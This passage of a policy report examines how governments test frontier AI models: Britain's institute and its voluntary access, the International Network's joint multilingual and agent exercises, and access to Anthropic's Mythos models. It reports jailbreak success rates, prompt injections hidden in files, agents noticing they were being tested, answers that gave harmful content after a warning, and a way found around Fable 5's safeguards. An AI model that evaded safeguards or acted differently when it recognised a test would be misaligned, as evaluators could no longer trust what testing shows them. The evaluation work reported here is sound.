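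Finally, the institute reports its findings. Developers need enough detail to fix a weakness, while ministers need to know what to do about it and how sure the testers are. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), written by the institute's directors on 29 November 2026, is about companies that use AI to build their next models. Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs the next day. According to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the directors "remain highly uncertain" but believe that capabilities could outrun the ability to control them. Burnham then proposed four principles for the G20 group of large economies, including independent checks by experts who might work inside the laboratories. Very few testers can write for a head of government, and fewer have one who will read what they write.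 Leung is both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

### Testing by permission

The institute can't insist on any of this, because British law gives it no power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that changing this would take legislation. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that MPs were already concerned that the institute had failed to get some models before release, although developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to provide them.

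In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Access returned after 17 days, when the White House reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called the reversal a big win for Britain. During those 17 days the institute's absorptive capacity was intact, with the same specialists and supercomputers as before, but it had no new models to test.

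Relying on goodwill may also affect what the institute is willing to say. Wählisch argues that an institute that criticises a developer too forcefully could endanger its future access. Companies can cite government testing in their reports without disclosing what the testers found or whether the companies' response satisfied them.

Members of Parliament want the law to change. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no statutory access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment. It points out that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The governing Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful developers in its 2024 manifesto,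 but had not introduced them by October 2026, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing. Ministers had also not used the powers to regulate AI safety that they gained in a policing law that year.

Britain's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before they went on sale. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes safeguards as improving while the institute works with companies to strengthen them, although every system tested remained vulnerable. This is good evidence that voluntary testing can find real faults, but it comes from companies that chose to take part, so it is a poor guide to what happens when a company refuses or disputes a finding.

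The government also argues that rules Britain made alone could restrict its access to foreign technology, including the models themselves. The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave this reason for rejecting mandatory independent testing in early December, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of models in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union after releasing them in the United States. Smith blames regulation, but Britain has no law on frontier models. If the comparison is sound, the EU's AI rules can account for only part of the four-point difference. A country with a smaller market than Britain's might well lose more access if it passed such a law.

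In October the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that, by Smith's account, would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. The clause would apply to foreign developers through their British customers, because a developer may count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre uses its model. Smith objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine such broad powers. The approach still deserves attention from other importing countries, because they have jurisdiction over the customers even when the developer is abroad.

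In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that Britain's early laws on child labour achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed its first four factory inspectors. Britain now has the opposite problem with AI, since it has inspectors but they need the developer's permission to examine a model.

### What other countries can copy

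The institute's most portable product is Inspect, a free toolkit for setting up repeatable tests, scoring them and comparing models. The institute published Inspect's code in May 2024. More than 240 people have contributed to the toolkit, and a companion collection holds more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research, a British testing firm, tried Inspect for three months and then retired its own software, because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR, an American evaluator, has built its testing platform on Inspect, and several other national institutes use the toolkit too.

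A testing team needs more than software for writing tests. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute also released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the rest of its technical system, which had taken two years to build. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* divides the system into five layers, which the institute invites other organisations to use as a plan for "building their own AISI".

| Layer | What the Playbook covers | What a new institute still has to supply |
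|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | A framework for tests that others can repeat and compare | Judgement about which tasks matter, and tasks in local languages |
| Isolate | Ways to match containment to the risk of a test | People who can judge that risk and watch the agents |
| Connect | A link to model providers that records use and controls cost | Agreements with the providers, for anything beyond the public product |
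| Run | The machines, data and computing that a researcher works with | A budget, and staff to maintain the system |
| Scale | Methods for hosting the largest open-weight models, which anyone can download | A supercomputer, or time on someone else's |

The right-hand column is mostly tacit skill and relationships, which can't be passed on in a document. The incident with the fake identities happened about six weeks after the institute published its guide to containment. If the people who wrote the guide could misjudge a test, a new team is unlikely to avoid such mistakes by reading it. Relationships are even harder to transfer, because a developer that trusts the British team has no reason to trust a body it has never dealt with.

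The institute also describes the Playbook as a snapshot. As with the donated tools in the earlier example, the gain will fade unless the newcomer has staff who keep practising. They can get some of that practice by working with other institutes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, often set up with British help, and some of them run joint tests through an International Network founded in 2024.

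### Germany starts late with plenty of money

In June 2026 Germany's National Security Council decided to create an AI security institute. A public debate about whether attackers could use Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, against the country's financial system had drawn wider attention to the issue. Germany has the money, engineers and universities, and it can download Inspect, which is available to anyone. It has also signed a joint statement on advanced AI with Britain, published by Britain's AI Security Institute on 30 June.

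By September, according to Wählisch, the main questions about the institute were still open. Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken were competing to host it. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wanted a narrow research body, with no regulatory role, to study the threats frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence wanted it to cover privacy, employment, healthcare and public services as well. A narrow institute would compete with Britain and the laboratories to hire the same few specialists, while a broad one could recruit doctors and labour lawyers but might spread its technical staff thinly.

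Germany also had not decided what happens after a tester finds something dangerous. Wählisch asks which authority could demand a correction, and when the cybersecurity office, the network regulator or the EU's AI Office would have to step in. Germany is better placed than Britain in this respect, because EU law already requires evaluation from some model developers. The power to act therefore exists, but nobody has yet connected it to the new institute.

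Politics can also undo such choices. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute and shifted its mission toward national security and competitiveness. Wählisch recommends stable funding and the freedom to publish unwelcome findings. Neither is expensive, but a government must give up some control over its testers.

### Whether AI agents can replace evaluators

If AI agents could write and run the tests, a new institute might need ten specialists where Britain needs a hundred. This is plausible because evaluators spend much of their day programming, running tests and reading logs, and agents are good at all three. But nobody seems to have measured how many evaluators agents could replace, and the evidence is indirect and mixed.

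AI agents might be able to do some of the work of building tests. The models that Britain tests can reliably complete cyber tasks about five times as long as models could a year earlier, and building a sandbox or a scoring program takes similar skills. Shared software has already saved Apollo months of work, and agents that adapt such software to a new language could save more. For the health ministry, the most useful application may be writing test questions. A nurse and a linguist could describe the dangerous mistakes they worry about, and an agent could turn the descriptions into several hundred questions for them to check.

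The events of summer 2026 are evidence against letting agents do the work unsupervised. In the incidents Narayan described to Parliament, agents worked for hours or days with little human involvement and did things their operators had not anticipated. An institute that uses agents to test other agents has to watch both. Agents also help little with steps that depend on trust, such as negotiating access or persuading a minister. And if the most informative evaluations need a lot of computing, agents may shift an institute's spending from salaries to computing without reducing it much.

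Agents may also speed up the developers as much as the regulators. If agents doubled the slow regulator's learning rate in the Nelson and Phelps example, the regulator would settle at 29 per cent of the frontier instead of 17. But if they also doubled the frontier's growth rate, it would stay at 17 per cent. De Zoete and Burnikell told the Prime Minister that there is evidence that AI is already accelerating the development of new models, so the second case is a real possibility.

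A country that saves on staff in this way takes on another dependency, because the most capable agents come from the companies whose models it wants to test. Those companies could withdraw the agents, as they withheld their new models from Britain in September. An open-weight model running on the institute's own computers would avoid that problem, but it would be a somewhat weaker assistant.

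## Kenya and Singapore in joint tests of AI models

A government without Britain's money can learn to test AI models by joining exercises that better-equipped institutes run. The main forum for these exercises began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

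Kenya and Singapore are the only members usually counted as part of the Global South. Singapore is included mainly because it belongs to the Group of 77 developing countries at the United Nations, although it is one of the richest countries in the world. Kenya is the only African member. Its special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo, represented it at the network's launch in San Francisco, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*.

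After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name omits the word "safety", which the Trump administration also removed from the American institute's name that year. The Network's joint tests had always focused mostly on measurement methods, so the new name probably changed the politics more than the work.

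### Ten languages and two models

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint exercise, a small trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 model in November 2024. In *International joint testing exercise*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) later drew the lesson that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

The second exercise, which ended in February 2025, is the most relevant to an importing country. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members checked whether safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests hold in languages other than English. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

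The English set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were attempts at jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its instructions. Another 148 concerned privacy, and intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime had 100 each. Some prompts were harmless, included to test whether the models refused too much. The members newly translated more than 6,000 prompts with a mix of human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results.

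Singapore's team then ran the tests in all ten languages. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and noted whether it was a refusal. Speakers of each language also graded the answers, and their verdicts overrode the AI judge's where the two disagreed.

On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time and the other 73.7 per cent. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, but every language was within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. On privacy, however, the English result was worse than the best result in another language, by about 8 per cent for one model and 14 per cent for the other.

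Jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time. Japan's team found that attacks on one model succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. Japan has plenty of training text in its language and a rich domestic industry, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain weak safeguards.

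The Kenyan graders found that Swahili answers often mixed in English or switched to it completely. The models made up more information in Swahili than in English, and sometimes repeated the prompt or answered a different question. In some cases a model refused clearly in English but gave part of the harmful answer in Swahili before refusing. One model refused to reveal a secret word and then revealed it.

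The comparison of human and AI graders is the most useful result for a small team, because human grading is slow. Vij and colleagues found that the AI judge disagreed with people on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, not including Swahili. The highest rate was 18.9 per cent, in Japanese.

A low rate of disagreement between an AI judge and people can hide a serious weakness in the judge, as the Japanese results show. On 400 prompts, people judged 81 of one model's answers unacceptable, and the AI judge passed 40 of them. For the other model, it passed 19 of 30. The judge disagreed with people about acceptability on only 10 and 5 per cent of all answers, because most answers were harmless, but it missed about half or more of the unacceptable ones. An evaluator who relied on it would have thought both models much safer than they were. In most of the answers it wrongly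 passed, the model opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, and the judge counted the warning in its favour.

These figures are limited because they come from a single run per language and, in most languages, a small number of graders. They also describe two 2024 models that newer versions have replaced, so they are weak evidence of what a Swahili speaker would get from a leading model today.

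The members also chose not to publish which model was which. In Swahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points in some categories, so a Kenyan hospital choosing between them would want to know which one scored higher. The graders apparently could see the model's identity, since the Japanese team recommended hiding it in future. Kenya's team may therefore have learned which model did better in each category, information that was not available to Kenyan buyers.

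### Fraud, leaks and hacking

The third exercise tested agents. The Network published it on 17 July 2025, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), and UK AISI called it the largest the members had run. Singapore led one of its two strands, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on hacking.

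Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the fraud and leaks strand used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was added, and Cantonese and Malay were dropped. Each agent could use simulated tools, such as a fake email program.

The tasks covered three kinds of situation. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to someone else. The remaining tasks were innocent but easy to handle carelessly. For example, a user might ask an agent to post a list of messages, one of which contained a password.

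One model passed 46 per cent of tasks on average across the languages and the other 23 per cent, far below the results for simple questions and answers. An agent also failed if it could not complete a harmless task, so the failure rates do not show how often the agents behaved dangerously. In English, agents could not complete about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. A more capable agent would pass more of these tasks without being any more careful, and it might also complete more of the harmful ones.

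The sample is also too small for fine comparisons. A pass rate of 46 per cent on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so most of the differences between languages could be due to chance. Seah and colleagues reasonably gave more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact figures.

AI judges were worse at grading agents than at grading single answers. Seah and colleagues used two AI judges, which disagreed with people on about 23 and 28 per cent of tasks on average, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The judges were usually too lenient. Some passed an agent that had started on a harmful request and then stopped to ask for clarification, which people counted as a failure.

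In the hacking strand, teams from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on two public sets of hacking tasks. They gave each model ten attempts per task and varied the settings one at a time. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. The models ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so the scores may be too low.

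Most of the lessons in the two strands are practical, and a new team would otherwise have to learn them through its own mistakes:

- Evaluators should read the record of what an agent did as well as checking the final result, because an agent can behave unsafely on the way to a harmless outcome.
- They should agree in advance on ambiguous tasks, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.
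- When they translate a task, they also have to translate the tools consistently. If a name changes in the task but not in the simulated address book, the agent fails for reasons unrelated to safety.
- Unrealistic tools give the test away, and some agents remarked that they were in a simulation.

The members applied lessons from one exercise to the next. After the multilingual exercise, they added a second AI judge, recorded more about the quality of each answer and kept the judges' verdicts off the graders' main sheets. The Network's published accounts up to July 2026 include no fourth exercise, so the newest joint results concern models from 2025 or earlier.

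### One leader and one contributor

Singapore and Kenya attended the same meetings and received the same documents but ended up in different roles, so exposure to outside knowledge alone does not determine a country's role.

| Work | Singapore | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual exercise | Led it, chose the settings, ran all ten languages, wrote the grading guide, analysed the results | Helped prepare the Swahili prompts, graded the answers and wrote the Swahili analysis |
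| Agents: fraud and leaks | Led it, ran the main tests, wrote the grading guide | Wrote ten of about 80 fraud tasks with their tools, translated the set into Swahili and graded the results |
| Agents: hacking | No named role | Analysed records of the agents' attempts, with four other members |
| Essays on open questions, 2026 | Wrote one on testing whole AI systems | No named role |

Cohen and Levinthal's theory predicts this difference, because Singapore had been investing in the subject for years. The government launched AI Verify, a testing framework for AI, in 2022. That year it also announced S$50 million for the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which became the country's AI safety institute in 2024. Singapore's developers had also built Moonshot, the open-source toolkit the team used for both exercises. Singapore's state is also unusually capable, and Pritchett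 and colleagues measured other countries against it.

Kenya started with diplomacy. President William Ruto appointed Thigo, the first such envoy in Africa, in March 2024. In *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, Opoku attributes the country's place in the Network to deliberate positioning. Kenya also had earlier work to build on. In the first edition of the index by Adams and colleagues, it was the only one of 41 African countries with evidence of work on AI safety and reliability by all three groups the index covers: lawmakers and policymakers, government agencies, and organisations outside government.

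Funding for Kenya's technical work is much less secure. The International Science Council (2026) found that most of Kenya's AI research funding still comes from foreign grants and multinational companies. The national strategy for 2025 to 2030 has an implementation budget of 152 billion shillings, about $1.2 billion, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget*. That budget also covers digital infrastructure, data and research, so it is a poor guide to what evaluators will receive. Kenya wrote the strategy with German, EU, Canadian and British partners, according to The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*.

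Staff numbers are harder to compare. The contributor lists for the two exercises give no affiliations, but they seem to group people by country. If so, Singapore had twelve people in each exercise, and Kenya had the same four people in both.

A comparison of two countries can't prove a theory, and Singapore also has more money and a more effective government than Kenya. But the comparison does suggest that membership alone does little to close a gap in prior knowledge.

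### Whether Kenya gained ability or visibility

There is some evidence that taking part improved the Kenyan team's skills. In its first exercise, the team worked only on Swahili. A few months later, the same people were writing fraud tasks, building simulated tools for them and analysing hacking attempts, none of which requires Swahili. Two exercises in quick succession with the same staff are also closer to sustained practice than a workshop is.

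How the members divided the work limited what Kenya could learn. It made sense for Singapore to run the tests, since it had the toolkit and the engineers, and for Kenya to grade the Swahili. This produced a better test in less time, but Kenya got no recorded practice in setting up and running one. Japan and Australia reran some of the multilingual tests on their own systems. If the Network wants to build ability as well as collect results, it could have Kenya do the same for Swahili, with Singapore's team available to help.

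Kenya could also do this without the Network. The datasets from the multilingual exercise are public, so four people could use them to test a current model at modest cost. A published Swahili test that a Kenyan team designed and ran on its own would be much better evidence of Kenya's ability than another joint exercise.

Such a team would also need a permanent employer. Vij and colleagues credit the Swahili analysis to "Kenya AISI", but Kenya's strategy says only that the country will "potentially" develop a national AI risk and safety institute, according to CIPIT's *Kenya's Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan*. CIPIT is a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Its mid-2026 review of Kenya's institutions, *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, describes a new Cabinet committee and a draft policy that would add a steering committee, a statutory council,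 a secretariat and technical working groups. These bodies could help with coordination, but the review doesn't mention any body that would test models.

Kenya also has limited power to act on test results. It had no dedicated AI law in early 2026 and relied on its Data Protection Act of 2019, though an AI bill was before parliament by the middle of the year. If the four graders found a dangerous flaw in a Swahili health assistant, it would be easier for them to tell the other members of the Network than to get the product withdrawn in Kenya.

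Visibility can attract money and offers of cooperation. In September 2026, days after naming Kenya in a threat report, Anthropic signed a joint declaration with the country on responsible AI, research and applications (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). Whether such a declaration helps Kenya oversee AI will depend on what evaluators get from it. An agreement that let the Kenyan team test a model with its safeguards off would help more than further joint statements.

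### Guidance for a team of five

In 2026 the Network began to turn its experience into written guidance. The first step was UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February, which lists eight points on which members agreed. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, publish enough for others to repeat it, state how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures. They should also check the quality of their work even when resources are short, for example by reading a model's recorded answers.

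The members left five questions open. The most important for a small country may be what evaluators should do first when they can't do everything.

In July the members completed their first best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), named after the Network's new initials. It covers tests that software grades automatically, often with another AI model, and it assumes that evaluators will use tests that already exist. The procedure is clear enough for a new team to follow:

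1. Define exactly what the test should measure and why.
2. Survey the public tests, read some of the questions, and reject any that are too easy for current models or that may have been in their training data.
3. Try out the instructions and settings on one part of the questions, and keep the rest for the final result.
4. Start with small runs to catch errors, and save a full record.
5. Check a sample of the automatic grades against human judgement, and report the margin of error.

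A team of five could do all of this. Inspect and Moonshot are free and include many ready-made tests. Two models answering 699 prompts each would produce about 1,400 answers, which one person could grade by hand in about 70 hours at three minutes per answer. The team might have two engineers, two people who know the language and the subject, and one who can explain the results to officials.

The third step is harder for small teams. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest for the final result. If the health ministry with the nurses' assistant had 300 questions, it would keep 60 to 90. A score of 85 per cent on 75 questions has a margin of about eight points either way. That is precise enough to identify a very bad assistant but not to choose between two decent ones. The ministry could reasonably do much less tuning and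 keep most of its questions for the final result, because it wants to know how the assistant behaves in ordinary use rather than how well it can perform at its best.

The bigger problem is that the guidance does not cover how to build a test or interpret the results, and it excludes agents and attempts to get around safeguards. A team working in English can often find a suitable public test, but a team checking whether an assistant gives safe advice on fever in Luo or Kikuyu will probably have to write its own, so the guidance omits the main part of its work. Interpretation matters just as much, because officials need to know whether a score of 85 per cent is good enough for a clinic. The guidance also has no section on testing in several languages, although the members had put languages on their list of agreed points five months earlier.

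UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises an essay by France's institute that gives practical advice on priorities. The essay recommends first asking what decision the test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step, then running a light test and going deeper only if it finds something. The ministry would therefore start with the mistakes that would make it cancel the contract, and ignore general knowledge scores that would not affect that decision.

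NAAIMES's July document left open which steps a poorly funded evaluator should put first and whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. Until NAAIMES members settle these questions, a small team that skips steps can't show that it skipped the right ones. For now, the guidance is good for checking a developer's claims on public tests but weak on the local testing that nobody else will do.

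### An institute for Africa

Kenya's membership in the Network does little for other African countries. Swahili is the only language of African origin in either exercise, and no other African government takes part. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) described Africa as excluded from the Network's discussions, although Kenya was a founding member.

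African researchers have proposed a safety institute for the whole continent. It would test models developed in Africa, study the risks that matter most in the region and design policies to reduce them. It would also work with universities, help national regulators and represent African priorities abroad. The researchers also want public tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly African Union forum that could negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all its members.

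Wiaterek and colleagues suggest starting smaller. The Africa AI Council, set up in 2025 by Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, would first bring together a temporary group of existing experts. A permanent task force would follow, building on existing research groups such as the ILINA Program. They argue that this would be faster and use fewer resources than waiting for each country to build its own institutions, which can take two years or more.

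They do not give a price, but the British figures allow a rough estimate. At Britain's £660,000 a year for each technical specialist, a staff of 20 would cost about £13 million, or £330,000 for each of the 40 countries. African salaries would be lower, but computing might well cost more. The total is small for a continent, but it may not seem small to finance ministries that struggle to pay nurses.

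People are probably the scarcer resource, and several projects already compete for them. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that the initiative gained momentum after talks between Ruto and the French president, Emmanuel Macron. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* announced another body. Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* reports that Eswatini has opened a centre to reduce dependence on foreign assessments. If each project hires three of the same dozen specialists, none will have a team that can run a serious test.

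A more basic objection is that an African institute would have little to test. The proposal emphasises models that Africans develop, but most of the AI that Africans use comes from abroad, and foreign developers have no obligation to let a regional body examine their models. Even Britain's institute, with its money and reputation, depends on developers' permission.

This objection is strong for testing new models for dangerous abilities before release, which usually requires early access and a version with weaker safeguards, but it is much weaker for the questions that African governments are best placed to answer. The multilingual exercise found large gaps in Swahili using only models that anyone could download, and the agent exercise included a closed model. An institute could also test products that African banks and ministries have already bought, with the buyers' permission and without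 asking the original developer.

A regional institute would still need others to act on its findings, because it could not order a ministry in Accra or Lusaka to drop a product. It would probably have the most influence through government purchasing, where a bad result in a local language gives the buyer a reason to demand a fix or choose another supplier. For that to work, the institute would have to publish results for each model by name, which the Network did not do in the multilingual and agent exercises.

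## Who could use and test Claude Mythos in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software flaws for general release. Governments spent much of the year negotiating for access to it and its successors. Some of these governments employ excellent specialists and others hardly any, so comparing them helps distinguish the effects of lacking access from those of lacking skill.

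### What each level of access can show

Model access means what a developer lets an evaluator use. It has four main levels, which support different conclusions.

| Level | What an evaluator can find out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How the product behaves in ordinary use, and whether its safeguards stop the attacks the evaluator tries | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
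| Version without safeguards | Dangerous abilities, as far as the evaluator manages to draw them out | Whether the public version's safeguards work, and whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test |
| Internals, such as the model's internal calculations as it answers | Signs that the model recognises a test or conceals something | What many of those signs mean, because methods for reading them are young |
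| Weights, the model's trained parameters | How the model behaves on the evaluator's own computers, in tests that others can repeat, and how easily further training removes its safeguards | How well the developer's separate safeguards work, and usually what the training data contained |

A full test of a commercial model needs both the public product and the version without safeguards. An evaluator who has only the version without safeguards learns nothing about the protections that ordinary users rely on.

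Testing a public AI product can miss much of what the underlying model can do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to trusted partners. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for risky cybersecurity requests and block them. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the blocked requests, and the user is notified. A ministry that tested Fable 5's hacking ability would therefore have been testing Opus 4.8 part of the time. Refusals would also be poor evidence of that ability, because Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests.

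Outsiders would also struggle to check the company's published scores. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for the newest version, gives cybersecurity results only for the restricted model, so nobody could reproduce them with the public one. On one benchmark, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61 per cent. The two figures are not comparable because each company used its own tasks, but this is explained in a footnote that a hurried official could easily miss.

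Partners use Mythos through Anthropic's API or the large cloud services rather than running it on their own computers. Anthropic can therefore switch the model off for everyone at once, as it did in June.

### The first fifty partners

Finding a software flaw is the first step in either fixing it or exploiting it. Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic decided to let defenders use the model before attackers had anything like it.

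Anthropic named eleven partners, all with headquarters in the United States. They were the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, and ten companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Newswav's *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* describes the first 50 or so organisations as mostly American companies.

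Anthropic soon wanted to add about 70 more, according to MEXC's *EU Seeks U.S. Talks Over AI Safety as Anthropic Plans Mythos Rollout* (2026), a repost relaying a CNBC report. The White House opposed this, and accounts of its reasons differ. The Wall Street Journal cited a shortage of computing power, which Anthropic denied in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*, a Bloomberg story, cites security concerns.

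### Whether Brussels needed Washington's permission

The European Commission had been asking for access since April. Finance ministers across Europe wanted banks in their countries to be able to check their own systems, and the eurozone's ministers discussed the matter on 4 May. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI gave the Commission access to one of its new models. In late May, Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access in person.

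By 29 May, according to MEXC, CNBC was reporting that Anthropic had told EU officials to seek American permission. CNBC's source, one anonymous person familiar with the talks, said the White House did not object to the EU in particular but worried about sharing Mythos with any foreign government. Britain's AI Security Institute was the only exception. The day before, Bloomberg had quoted one unnamed person who thought a decision would likely need US approval. Both reports may rely on the same person, so they count as little more than one source.

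The report is probably right in substance. The White House had already blocked one expansion, and Anthropic later described coordinating with the US government over partners abroad. But neither Anthropic nor the Commission appears to have published confirmation of the instruction, and no known law required permission in May. The evidence best fits an informal clearance that Anthropic chose to respect. If so, the obstacle could be removed. At the start of June, Anthropic offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, but sources told Agence Europe that the two sides still had to settle terms for "secure access".

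The larger expansion came on 2 June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before it could start. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name them. The fullest list of countries comes from one person who spoke to the Financial Times, and is repeated in Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*. The fifteen countries listed are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain, eight countries in continental Europe, Japan, South Korea and India.

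India is the only one of the fifteen countries that is not high-income, and the number of Indian organisations is not public. The list includes no country in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia, though it may be incomplete. This is partly because Anthropic looked for organisations whose software others depend on. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Fewer than twenty countries have that many inhabitants, so a national bank or tax authority in a smaller country could hardly qualify, however badly it needed help.

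### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the concern behind the order. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

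The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws, and that many weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same ones. It also reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre considered the safeguards very strong. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but other governments could not check either side's claims. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that Washington did not publish the order, and Fable 5 was unavailable. When the model came back, a new classifier blocked the disputed method in more than 99 per cent of cases, so a foreign evaluator could no longer repeat the original test.

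Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export control law, which normally governs the transfer of sensitive technology, because it covered the mere use of a model. Clearance, which had looked informal in May, was now a legal requirement. British officials asked for an exemption and were told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The Commission told Reuters that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

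The order did not cut off every user. According to Techzine, it did not explicitly mention the older Mythos Preview, and *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names Cisco and the security firm Dragos among those that kept access to it. ENISA seems to have had only an invitation to use Mythos, although some outlets wrote that it had been cut off.

On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, about 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still coordinating their access with the government. Officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US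 lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

Anthropic had closer ties to the US government after the dispute than before it. It promised American evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work with them, and computing power for their tests. It made no comparable promise to importing countries.

### Three kinds of access by December

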